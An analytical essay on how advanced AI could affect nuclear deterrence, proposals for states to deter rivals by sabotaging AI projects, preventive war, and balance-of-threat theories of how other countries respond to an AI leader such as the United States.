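The political scientist James Fearon, writing for Kreps and colleagues in September 2025, argues that AI will not undo the main effect of nuclear weapons on war. He begins with Thomas Schelling's point from the 1960s that an attacker once had to defeat a country's army before destroying its cities, but a nuclear power can destroy the cities first. A state that would lose any conventional war can therefore still do terrible damage to an invader if it has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate.

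Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy. Yet the United States, with thousands more warheads, can neither safely invade it nor make it give up its weapons. He compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival can outbid a much richer one. But the example doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, since nobody invaded North Korea in the half-century before its first nuclear test either. It had China as an ally, and its conventional weapons could devastate Seoul.

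AI could remove this protection only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed almost every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same moment. Thousands of parts and people would have to perform correctly the first time, and nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target. An AI could simulate the attack, but no one would know whether the simulation was accurate.

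The defender can also make some choices at random, so that no intelligence could predict them. Fearon imagines a general who picks a line of attack by tossing a coin, and a submarine captain could choose a patrol area the same way. If missiles became unreliable, a state could deliver its bombs by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate government might smuggle small bombs into enemy cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

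Edward Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), a book Fearon draws on, focuses on the problem of finding hidden forces. An attacker has to combine data from satellites, radar, sonar and other sensors into one reliable picture, a task called sensor fusion. Geist argues from results in theoretical computer science that even a superintelligent AI could not do this on the scale required in a useful time. Decoys would make it harder still. But an attacker might accept a good guess instead of an exact answer, which weakens the computer science argument. Missing information is harder to overcome, because no algorithm can recover a signal that no sensor picked up.

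### How many warheads have to survive?

In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of a podcast interview, the two researchers argue that even a first strike that destroyed 95 percent of a Russian or Chinese nuclear arsenal would leave the stakes unchanged, because the surviving 5 percent could still do enormous damage.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay that takes a more pessimistic view of deterrence, puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. Let s be the chance that each warhead survives the first strike, and m the chance that a surviving warhead gets past missile defences. The chance that at least one reaches its target is

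1 − (1 − s × m)^600

| Share destroyed in the first strike | Expected survivors | Chance that at least one lands, no defence | Chance that at least one lands, defence stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 99% | 6 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 45% | 6% |

The last column supports the essay's best argument, which is that missile defences would only have to stop the few missiles left after a first strike, rather than a full attack. But the attacker would have to trust a 99.9 percent success rate that it had never been able to test.

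The calculation also assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others, which would not be true in practice. Sinking one submarine destroys every warhead aboard, and an attack on the command system might stop the whole force from firing. But one mistake about the submarines' locations could leave all of them afloat.

### How AI could weaken second-strike forces

Some writers expect much more from AI than Fearon does. Lawfare discusses a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent systems will find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that satellites might track submarines by their wakes, or that a state could fill the oceans with autonomous sensors. But it says finding the weapons would probably not be enough, because the attacker would still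 have to destroy them all before anyone could order a launch. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai.

A cyberattack on the networks that carry launch orders could be faster than a physical attack. Fearon replies that the damage would probably be temporary and that states can disconnect these networks more thoroughly from outside ones. Some orders must still travel by radio, and for those he suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 make the printed tables look more important, because no mathematical advance can break a truly random code that its users keep secret and use only once. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that an attacker cannot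 test its method on a nuclear network without risking war. They also note that some states have systems designed to retaliate even after losing contact with their leaders.

Missile defence is the most expensive route. By the essay's figures, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because it could not know in advance where the missile would be launched. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years to build, which would give a rival time to add warheads. Factories run by AI might shorten that, but the rival would see the shield being built.

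The essay concludes that nuclear weapons only give a state more time. A state that uses that time to develop its own AI can keep repairing its deterrent, so the author thinks the United States probably could not overcome China's. Russia has far more warheads than China but little AI, and the smaller nuclear powers have neither large arsenals nor much AI. Fearon thinks even a state without advanced AI would have many ways to respond. His disagreement therefore matters much more for Pakistan or North Korea than for China.

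Fearon concedes that restoring a weakened deterrent could require a costly and dangerous arms race. Some of his own remedies are dangerous. Bombs hidden in foreign cities could fall into the wrong hands or explode by accident, and he calls it dangerous to program missiles to need no further contact after launch. A crisis during the repairs would be especially risky, since a state that expected to lose its weapons might feel pressure to use them. Nuclear deterrence therefore also depends on timing, because the state has to notice that its forces are becoming vulnerable and fix them before the leader can exploit the weakness.

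### What nuclear weapons do not protect

A nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes are very high. No government would risk nuclear war because American AI models had driven its software companies out of business or its neighbours had started siding with Washington in trade talks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says that nuclear deterrence does not end coercion, intense competition or even the risk of war.

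An AI leader could exploit this by making a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. This would be risky, because nobody can be sure which demand would lead a frightened government to use its nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can also decline without being attacked. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it dissolved in 1991. Historians still argue over how much the cost of competing with the United States contributed to its collapse.

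Most states have no nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Gulf states would need an ally to threaten nuclear retaliation on their behalf, and they would have to trust that ally to keep its word. Building their own weapons would also take time, and a rival might attack before the weapons were ready. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, although Iran had not built a bomb.

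### Threatening to disable AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to stop a leader before it becomes dominant. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper predicts that states will threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

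Advocates of deterrence by sabotage argue that states have a strong reason to intervene if a rival tries to build a superintelligence. The rival could develop weapons that nobody else can match if it controls the superintelligence, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that other states also have the means to intervene, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chain for chips is fragile. A state could start by secretly degrading a training run and, if that failed, attack power supplies or buildings. A government that expected this would have less reason to start building a superintelligence.

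Hendrycks and Khoja describe such threats as an effort to maintain "some balance of power". Sabotage reduces the leader's capability instead of adding to the follower's, as arms and alliances do, so it can work much faster. In the earlier example, where the ratio doubled every year and the response came a year too late, sabotage that halved the leader's capability would make up for the delay. If each attack only stopped the leader's progress for three months, the follower would need four successful attacks, and the leader would be on its guard after the first.

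Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its programme loses the programme, they argue, and sabotage would cost it about the same. Suppose success is worth V to the state, the attempt costs C, and sabotage stops it with probability s. On these numbers alone, the state should go ahead if

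(1 − s) × V > C

The objection is slightly too strong, because a state that stops early at least saves the cost. But if success is worth ten times the cost, sabotage must work more than 90 percent of the time to deter, and if it is worth a hundred times the cost, more than 99 percent. So the leaders who expect the most from superintelligence are the hardest to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if a state goes ahead, because that state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less provocative methods. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly predicts that such deterrence would slow AI progress but not permanently halt it. Slower progress could be enough for a follower that needs only another year or two.

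### Would the threat work in practice?

Rivals first need some idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis warned that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years. They add that a red line need not be exact, since the United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no one has shut down its power grid.

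Unlike a blackout, however, automated research is not obvious to everyone. METR's findings at Anthropic show how hard this red line would be to apply. Anthropic had not crossed it, because its research still needed people, but AI was already doing much of what the line is meant to prevent. A foreign government without METR's access would have had to establish this through spies.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the same objection. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information raises the risk of war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than their own proposal. Their reply is partly fair, but a policy of attacking rivals who get too close to superintelligence depends more on good information than a policy of protecting oneself does.

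The attacker must also be able to do enough damage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an argument he made with Rehman and Mueller that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might need to hit only the few largest sites if it struck during training. Once training is over, the developer can store copies of the model elsewhere, so destroying one data centre achieves much less. China might do more harm by cutting off Taiwan's chip exports, but that would also be more likely to start a war with the United States.

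Leaders can protect their projects by spreading them out and hardening them. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take time and slow development, and they want states to avoid hardening that looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for deliberate vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences. But AI companies must also defend themselves against thieves and ordinary hackers, so they have a stronger reason to improve their security.

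*Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree in advance on a ladder of responses, starting with mild ones, and to develop inspections that could eventually replace sabotage. Such an agreement would help, but it would require enough trust for governments to discuss how they planned to attack each other's companies.

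Secret sabotage carries less risk of war but is a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if the victim cannot identify the attacker, and that early attacks can serve as a warning that the victim has crossed a line. But a government that thinks its training run failed because of a software fault will not know it has been warned.

Nuclear deterrence also protects the leader's data centres. If Fearon is right, China can rely on its second-strike force and has little reason to risk bombing American data centres. If he is wrong, China has more reason to attack but is less able to deter the American response. Open attacks on AI projects are therefore a poor backup when nuclear deterrence is failing, and hacking is the more plausible form of sabotage.

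### When would a state attack to stop a rival?

A preventive attack is one a state makes because it expects to be worse off if it waits. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three ways AGI might lead to one. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

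The second finding reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader. One likely reason is that a state with AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have better weapons, whereas a state without it would have to act on a forecast. The United States was in a position similar to the leader's when it had nuclear weapons and its rivals were still developing them. American officials discussed preventive attacks on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s and on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but presidents let both countries build the bomb.

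Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the revised version of the study, which gives four factors that affect the risk:

- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival, or extreme demands from it, is inevitable.

The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. A series of crisis exercises at RAND provides a little evidence that such beliefs affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Actual leaders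 might be more cautious, because they would have to live with any war that followed.

Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side could dominate. He writes that neither American nor Chinese officials seemed to expect such a moment. That was before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, and officials who have read the report may now be less relaxed.

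### Preparing to survive a rival's lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published in April, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a more defensive strategy. They advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. Their goal is to avoid disaster whoever gets to AGI first, not to win the race or slow it. They model the strategy on the Cold War, when both superpowers became safer once neither could disarm the other.

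Mazarr's version adds public promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because peace then depended on making a first strike useless, while MAIM makes the threat of one permanent.

Resilience does not depend on a red line, and a state can start building it before it knows how far behind it is. But it is expensive, and most of the money must be spent before any attack. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, also warns that partial protection may achieve little, since an attacker can choose whatever remains exposed. A rival might also misread the effort, because data centres that can survive an attack are useful both to a state that wants to be safe and to one that plans to dominate. A follower that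 had been counting on sabotage might decide to act before the data centres were finished.

Smaller states could copy the cheaper parts of the strategy. They could make sure hospitals, banks and military communications can work without a foreign AI service, store open-weight models and the hardware to run them, and practise switching to them. These measures would make a sudden loss of access less damaging and give states more time to find another supplier, but would not let them match the leader's power or win back markets from its companies.

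## When does an AI leader look like a threat to other states?

A government will spend money on defending itself against an AI leader only if it thinks the leader might use its advantage against it. Few governments seem to think this of the United States, despite its enormous lead in computing power. Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory could explain this, because it distinguishes threat from power.

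### The four sources of threat

Walt noticed that many alliances were far stronger than they needed to be. States that only wanted to offset a rival's power would have little reason to keep adding allies after they had matched it. Yet in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), he points out that most other rich countries sided with the United States in 1950, when it produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent. In a Fletcher Security Review interview, *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), he estimated that the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 had something like a hundred times Iraq's economic output.

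Stephen Walt concluded that a state's total power, meaning its wealth, population and armed forces, is only one source of threat. Distance also matters, because states can do more harm to their neighbours than to faraway countries. A state also looks more dangerous if its forces are suited to conquest, and if its leaders seem to want other people's territory or a say in who governs them. For western Europe, the Soviet Union was weaker than the United States, but it was closer, its forces were better suited to conquest, and its intentions seemed more aggressive.

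On Walt's theory, alliances can shift when a state starts to behave differently, even if its strength has not changed. Finland and Sweden stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was stronger than Russia is now, but applied to join after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Walt's theory would be in doubt if states often combined against a strong but distant and restrained country, if they usually sided with whoever threatened them most, or if a leader turned on its allies and they did nothing to protect themselves. One small country giving in would be weak evidence against it, because Walt expects weak or isolated states to do that sometimes.

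In 1946 Iran was weak, and the neighboring Soviet Union was backing a breakaway government in northern Iran. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, tried concessions, including an oil agreement and cabinet posts for three members of the communist Tudeh party. In October he expelled them from the cabinet, before the United States had promised him anything firm, and then prepared to retake the north. Walt counts this as balancing, although some historians give more of the credit to the American ambassador, who was privately urging Iran to resist.

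### What makes AI threatening

The United States has received most of the world's AI compute, which would make it every other country's main worry if total power decided which states look threatening. But a large stock of compute may frighten other states less than a large army, because its military value depends on how well the armed forces absorb it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made this point to the OpenAI staff who interviewed senior security officials for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026).

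Distance protects countries less from cyber operations than from armies, and AI lets an intruder attempt more break-ins with fewer skilled people. Pruet and colleagues mention an older technology with a similar effect. The marine chronometer, developed for commercial navigation, let ships work out their longitude, and European navies could soon reach countries that had been beyond their range. Armies still have to travel, so Vietnam has more to fear from AI in the Chinese army than from AI in the American one.

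A geographically distant supplier can also be close to a country if it runs the country's email, cloud storage and AI models. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court, but the court later chose to move to German open-source software.

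Offensive capability is harder to judge in AI than in armies. Soviet tank divisions in East Germany were plainly suited to an invasion. The same AI model can find software flaws for a manufacturer to repair or for a spy to exploit, and inspecting the model doesn't reveal which its owner intends. Other states have to look at who may use it and whether the owner reports the flaws it finds. When the United States told Britain about the encryption weaknesses of 2026, British officials had reason to see the American effort as defensive. A government that heard only the vague public warning could fear that the Americans were already reading its messages.

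Civilian research can be threatening too. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so the next decade brings a century of progress. New missile submarines might then be easy to find long before the end of their planned service. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and would have to worry about such an advance even if an ally made it.

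The fourth source of threat is aggressive intent, which other states have to judge in both a government and its companies. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which could mean dominance over China or over everybody. The companies may want something milder, but they may not get their way. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a foreign government could be reassured by the limits the company wanted or alarmed by the way Washington punished it. Chinese law requires companies to support state intelligence work, so foreigners have less reason to distinguish a Chinese company's intentions from the party's. However, a Chinese open-weight model running on a country's own computers gives Beijing less leverage over that country than a rented American model gives Washington.

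### How the United States and China look from elsewhere

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States to name their country's most important ally and its greatest threat. In Canada, 59 percent named the United States as the greatest threat and 55 percent named it as the top ally, so at least 14 percent gave both answers. In the same round of surveys, a median of 53 percent across 25 countries, including the United States, trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Trust was low for both AI leaders, though trust in a country's ability to regulate AI is not a direct measure of whether people see it as a threat.

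Europe has changed its view of the United States the most. In November 2025, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, polled 25,949 people in 21 countries. On average across the EU countries polled, 16 percent called the United States an ally, while 20 percent called it a rival or an enemy. That December, Denmark's military intelligence service wrote that the United States no longer ruled out using military force, even against allies. The American National Security Strategy, published the same month, referred to cultivating resistance within European countries to their current course, which comes close to seeking a say in who governs them. Russia is still the nearer military danger for most Europeans, and China worries them partly because it helps Russia.

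**Japan** has much more reason to fear China. About half the Japanese in Pew's survey named China as the greatest threat, and the 2022 National Security Strategy calls it Japan's greatest strategic challenge. In January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of civilian goods with military uses, after the Japanese prime minister suggested that an attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use its forces. Tokyo probably sees an American AI lead as protection, at least while the alliance holds.

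**India** worries about two neighbours that cooperate. In Pew's survey, 41 percent of Indians named Pakistan as the greatest threat and 33 percent named China. Most of the interviews took place before India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. A senior Indian general later said that China had given Pakistan live information on Indian deployments during the fighting. Better AI would make that kind of help more valuable. The United States is far away and has no claim on Indian territory, but in August 2025 it raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, partly because India was buying Russian oil. In February 2026, the United States and India agreed to reduce those tariffs.

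Pew's survey did not cover **the Gulf states**, but events suggest what they fear. In 2025 Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Qatar's capital. Neither attack came from the United States or China, the two AI leaders, though Israel is a close American partner. The Gulf governments want American protection from their neighbours. China buys much of their oil and is too far away to threaten them with an army.

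Southeast Asia is divided over whether to side with the United States or China. In early 2025, the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asked 2,023 people from government, business, research, the media and civil society which of the two their region should choose if it had to. Overall, 52.3 percent chose the United States and 47.7 percent chose China. In the Philippines, whose ships the Chinese coast guard often confronts, 86 percent chose the United States, but in Indonesia 72 percent chose China. The respondents were informed professionals rather than the general public, and they answered before the American tariffs of April 2025.

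Proximity and conduct explain these differences better than total power does, since the United States is equally powerful seen from Manila or Jakarta. But none of the questions about allies and threats mentioned AI, and people who fear the United States over tariffs or territory may not be thinking about its AI models.

### Have America's friends begun to balance against it?

In *Alliances in a Unipolar World* (2009), Walt wrote that states were unlikely to balance militarily against a single superpower unless it began a major effort to expand. On 23 January 2026, in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, he asked whether formerly friendly states were at last beginning to balance against the United States. 2026 is a better test than most because he made the prediction before he knew the outcome.

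The conduct Walt lists in his 2026 article bears mostly on intent, and the list does not include AI. President Trump had claimed Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and voiced designs on Canada and Panama. He had used tariffs to extract concessions, attacked more than half a dozen countries and treated foreign leaders with contempt. Walt believes that deploying immigration agents in American cities also made it harder for foreigners to dismiss this conduct as an aberration.

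He admits that close allies had been slow to respond, because breaking with the United States is harmful and each country would prefer others to go first. Britain and South Korea had tried flattery and small concessions. His main evidence of change is Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who flew to Beijing that month to announce a new strategic partnership and then, at Davos, urged middle powers to work together instead of competing for favour.

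Events soon afterwards gave him some support. The European Union and India agreed a trade deal on 27 January, and France announced that its civil servants would replace American video-call software with a French system by 2027. But Brussels and New Delhi had begun negotiating in 2007, and a trade deal does not protect a country from military attack. Carney's deal with China was mainly about tariffs on electric cars and farm products. When Trump threatened Canada with a 100 percent tariff over it, Carney said he did not intend to seek free trade with China.

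The threat to Greenland also receded. UnHerd reported that Trump promised at Davos not to use force, although he still wanted the island. Haass (2026), in *Rupture*, thought the immediate crisis had passed but had left deeper doubts about whether anyone could rely on the United States. The Washington Examiner's *Continental drift* is more relaxed, suggesting that allies have learned that Trump makes outrageous demands and settles for less. Even on that account, the tactic erodes trust. Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, told Europeans who thought they could defend themselves without the Americans to "keep on dreaming", according to Dawn. Rutte has a reason to say this, since his job is to hold the alliance together, but Europe does depend on American intelligence, transport aircraft and nuclear weapons.

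In Asia, states have moved closer to the United States. The newspaper column *Trump Is Teaching the World to Fear America* (2026) notes that Japan, India, Australia and Vietnam have tightened security ties with Washington because of China. By March, Walt's language had hardened, and *The United States Has Become a Rogue State* (2026) offered advice on how other countries could respond.

So far, allies have mostly hedged, with some soft balancing. Neither Canada nor Denmark has left NATO, and European rearmament is aimed mainly at Russia. Stronger evidence of balancing would be allies closing bases to American forces or building a shared reserve of computing power in case Washington cut them off. Walt can fairly say that alliances take time to change, but if allies do no more than this over another five years, that will start to count as evidence against his argument.

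### Can threat be measured before states react to it?

Critics object that scholars often decide which state was threatening by looking at whom others opposed. If Japan balances against China, they conclude that China was the greater threat, but if Japan had balanced against the United States, they could have cited American threats instead. Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, trace the problem to Walt's combining power and intentions without giving them fixed weights. They quote his admission that one cannot tell in advance which source of threat will matter most in a given case, which means that almost any rational alliance fits his theory.

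Marks out of ten, invented for the purpose, show when the missing weights matter.

| | Total power | Nearness | Offensive capability | Aggressive intent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States seen from Japan | 10 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 23 |
| China seen from Japan | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 30 |
| United States seen from Indonesia | 10 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 26 |
| China seen from Indonesia | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 24 |

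For Japan, China remains the greater threat unless total power counts at least 2.75 times as much as each of the other sources. For Indonesia, doubling the weight of nearness reverses the order, with scores of 29 and 30. The theory therefore gives a fairly definite answer about Japan but hardly any about Indonesia, where a researcher could choose the weights after seeing what Jakarta did.

John Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, argued that almost nothing could count as evidence against realism as a whole, a problem that Fiammenghi also recognised. In Vasquez's account, Waltz predicted that states would balance against power, and when Walt found that they did not, he called his own theory a refinement instead of treating the finding as a failure. Schweller then counted bandwagoning as support for realism too.

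Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, replied that Vasquez relied on a model of scientific progress that historians and philosophers of science had largely abandoned, and that he mistook ordinary disagreement among realists for decay. This answers Vasquez better than it answers the charge of circularity. Walt had conceded in 1988 that a balance of threats would be difficult to measure, but added that the balance of power is too. However, researchers can count Chinese warships without knowing Japan's alliances, while they often take their evidence of intent from the same diplomacy they want to explain.

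Researchers can reduce the circularity by recording perceived threats before seeing how states respond. The Danish intelligence report appeared before the Greenland crisis of January 2026, and the surveys are dated, so both can be compared with later spending. The theory would pass this test if fear of the United States in those records predicts which governments later pay for independent computing power, after allowing for how rich they are. It would fail if rich countries pay for it regardless of how much they fear the United States.

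### How a leader could look less threatening

An AI leader cannot move further away from other states, and it will not want to give up its power, so it has to work on the other two sources of threat, its offensive capabilities and how others perceive its intentions. The easiest step for the United States is to stop claiming its allies' territory, which has nothing to do with AI. Walt (2002), in *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"*, argued that self-restraint also serves the strongest state, because it will achieve less if others resent or fear it.

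The leader could also show that it uses its models mainly for defence, by reporting the software flaws they find to the manufacturers and warning foreign governments promptly. Pruet and colleagues want AI developers to help governments understand when AI will speed up military science and how far it lowers the cost of cyberattacks. This information would help other states judge the leader's capabilities, though the truth might frighten them more.

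A leader can reassure its partners more convincingly with steps it cannot reverse than with promises. For example, it could let them store and run copies of its models on their own hardware, and keep using them after a dispute. Partners would find this credible because it would reduce the leader's power over them. But it would also make the models easier for China to steal, so a leader might refuse even if it had no wish to bully its partners, and they could not be sure of its motive.

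A leader's promises not to coerce its partners become less believable as its lead grows, even if it means them when it makes them. Suppose cooperation with a partner is worth 10 a year to the leader, and coercing the partner would bring a single gain of 40 but end cooperation until the partner needed the leader again. If the partner could manage without the leader for five years, the leader would lose 50 in cooperation and would do better to keep its word. If the lead has grown so much that the partner must come back after two years, the leader would lose only 20, so it would gain by breaking its promise. The partner can work this out in advance.

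Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It gives partners a reason to ask for hardware, stored models and contractual rights early, while the leader still needs their chips, markets or bases. A new president can also abandon a predecessor's restraint, and an AI company can change its policies or owners. In *American Primacy*, Walt (2002) listed the option to "go it alone" as an advantage of being far ahead, because it improves a leader's bargaining position. A country deciding whether to run its ministries on American AI has reason to doubt that the terms will last, because the United States would have that option.

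## When do smaller states side with an AI leader?

Governments keep signing contracts for American AI even though they have reason to doubt that the terms will last. Some fear what would happen if they refused, and others expect to profit. Many were American allies decades before language models existed, so they have not changed sides. Because their motives differ, these governments would probably not all respond the same way if the United States fell behind or began to bully its partners, even if their contracts look alike.

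### Siding out of fear

Walt (1985) argues in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* that siding with a threatening state is usually unwise. A state that allies with the dominant power has to trust it to remain benevolent. A state that joins the weaker side has more influence because its partners need it more, and none of them can easily dominate it.

Walt argues that the exceptional states that bandwagon, or side with the threatening state, are mostly weak or lack useful allies, as in his Middle East cases, especially if the threatening state is nearby. He also expects more bandwagoning once a war is under way, especially when the result is no longer in doubt.

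Finland met most of these conditions after 1944. It had lost two wars to the Soviet Union, shared a long border with it and could not expect any Western power to fight for it. In 1948 it signed a treaty promising to resist a German attack on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. Finland kept its elected government and its market economy, but for decades its leaders took care not to offend Moscow.

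*Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis* (Carter 2022) tested statistically when weak states form alliances with aggressors. It found that they ally with aggressive neighbours when they face an external threat, and especially when they also have serious political trouble at home. The result supports Walt's claims about weakness and nearness as well as his critics' claims about domestic politics. Carter advises states that want to preserve the existing order to help unstable countries build working institutions before an aggressor recruits them. But the test concerns military alliances with regional aggressors, so it is a better guide to China's weaker neighbours than to countries buying AI from a distant United States.

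Another recent explanation, by the political scientist Dylan Motin, does not include domestic weakness. *Bandwagoning in International Relations*, E-International Relations' review of his book, lists his three causes of siding with a potential hegemon: its offensive capabilities, an existing conflict with a third rival, and whether another great power offers support.

On either account, fear should lead few states to side with the United States at present. Most are far away, and those that feel threatened could still turn to China. Latin America is the most likely exception. In February 2025, after President Trump had threatened to take back the Panama Canal, Panama announced that it would leave China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. AI could make such cases more common because cyber operations reduce the protection that distance gives. It could also do so if the American lead grew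 so large that China could no longer help anyone, since every country would then be a weak state without allies.

### Siding for gain

Schweller thinks states choose sides in the hope of gain more often than Walt's findings suggest, because Walt studied only states that faced a serious threat.

Schweller calls one kind of opportunist a jackal, after the animal that follows a lion to eat its leftovers. In August 1805, for example, Napoleon promised to increase Bavaria's power whenever he could, in return for 20,000 troops. The following year, he enlarged Bavaria and several other middle-sized German states at the expense of tiny ones.

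States also "pile on" at the end of a war, when they already know who will win. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan on 23 February 1945. It had wanted to stay neutral, but the Allies had decided that only countries that had joined the war by 1 March could attend the founding conference of the United Nations.

A third motive is the belief that one side represents the "wave of the future". Schweller argues that Sputnik won the Soviet Union more followers than military pressure ever could, because poorer countries saw communism as a way to get ahead. In Japan, the German victories of May 1940 revived support for an alliance with Hitler, and "Don't miss the bus" became a popular slogan. Bandwagoning can also spread from country to country, with each change of side making the next one easier.

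To predict how states will behave, Schweller compares how much each would sacrifice to gain something new with how much it would sacrifice to keep what it has. A "lion" would sacrifice much more to keep what it has, and it defends the existing order. A "jackal" would sacrifice somewhat more for new gains and has limited aims, while a "wolf" would sacrifice far more for them and will risk everything to expand. "Lambs" would sacrifice little for either purpose, and they tend to appease the strong, follow the prevailing trend or stay out of the way.

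Schweller's examples show that bandwagoning for gain happens, but not how often. Motives are also hard to separate, because governments seldom admit to greed. In its treaty with Napoleon, Baden cited threats to the independence of the German states, but the historian R.B. Mowat thought its ruler simply wanted more land. Siding with the strong is also more dangerous than Schweller claims. Bavaria sent about 30,000 men to Russia with Napoleon in 1812, lost most of them, and changed sides a year later. Japan allied itself with Germany in 1940 and was ruined by 1945.

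The "wave of the future" is the closest match to AI. A government that expects AI to transform its economy has reason to get close to the companies building it, whether or not it likes or fears those companies' home country. Turkey's deadline could also have a modern counterpart if an AI leader offers good terms only to countries that join its system early. There is no clear case yet of an AI jackal, a state that supports a leader's AI programme in exchange for a free hand against a neighbour.

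States that side with a leader for profit will stay only as long as they profit, and the leader can also drive them away. Schweller, for example, doubts that the coalition that defeated Napoleon would have formed if Napoleon had not attacked his own allies and neutral states.

### Allies that have not moved

Japan has been an American ally since 1951. If American AI makes the United States far stronger and Japan simply stays in the alliance, a researcher who looks only at which states are allied with the strongest one will count Japan as a bandwagoner. But Japan chose the alliance for other reasons and still has them, above all its concern about China.

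A better test of bandwagoning is whether the terms of the relationship have changed. In a passage Schweller quotes, Walt describes bandwagoning as an unequal exchange in which the weaker state makes lopsided concessions, accepts a subordinate role and tolerates illegitimate acts by its partner. Japan may have begun to do some of this. In 2025 it promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs than Trump had threatened. If Japan made similar concessions every year to keep its access to frontier models, it would be bandwagoning, even if its alliance treaty had not changed.

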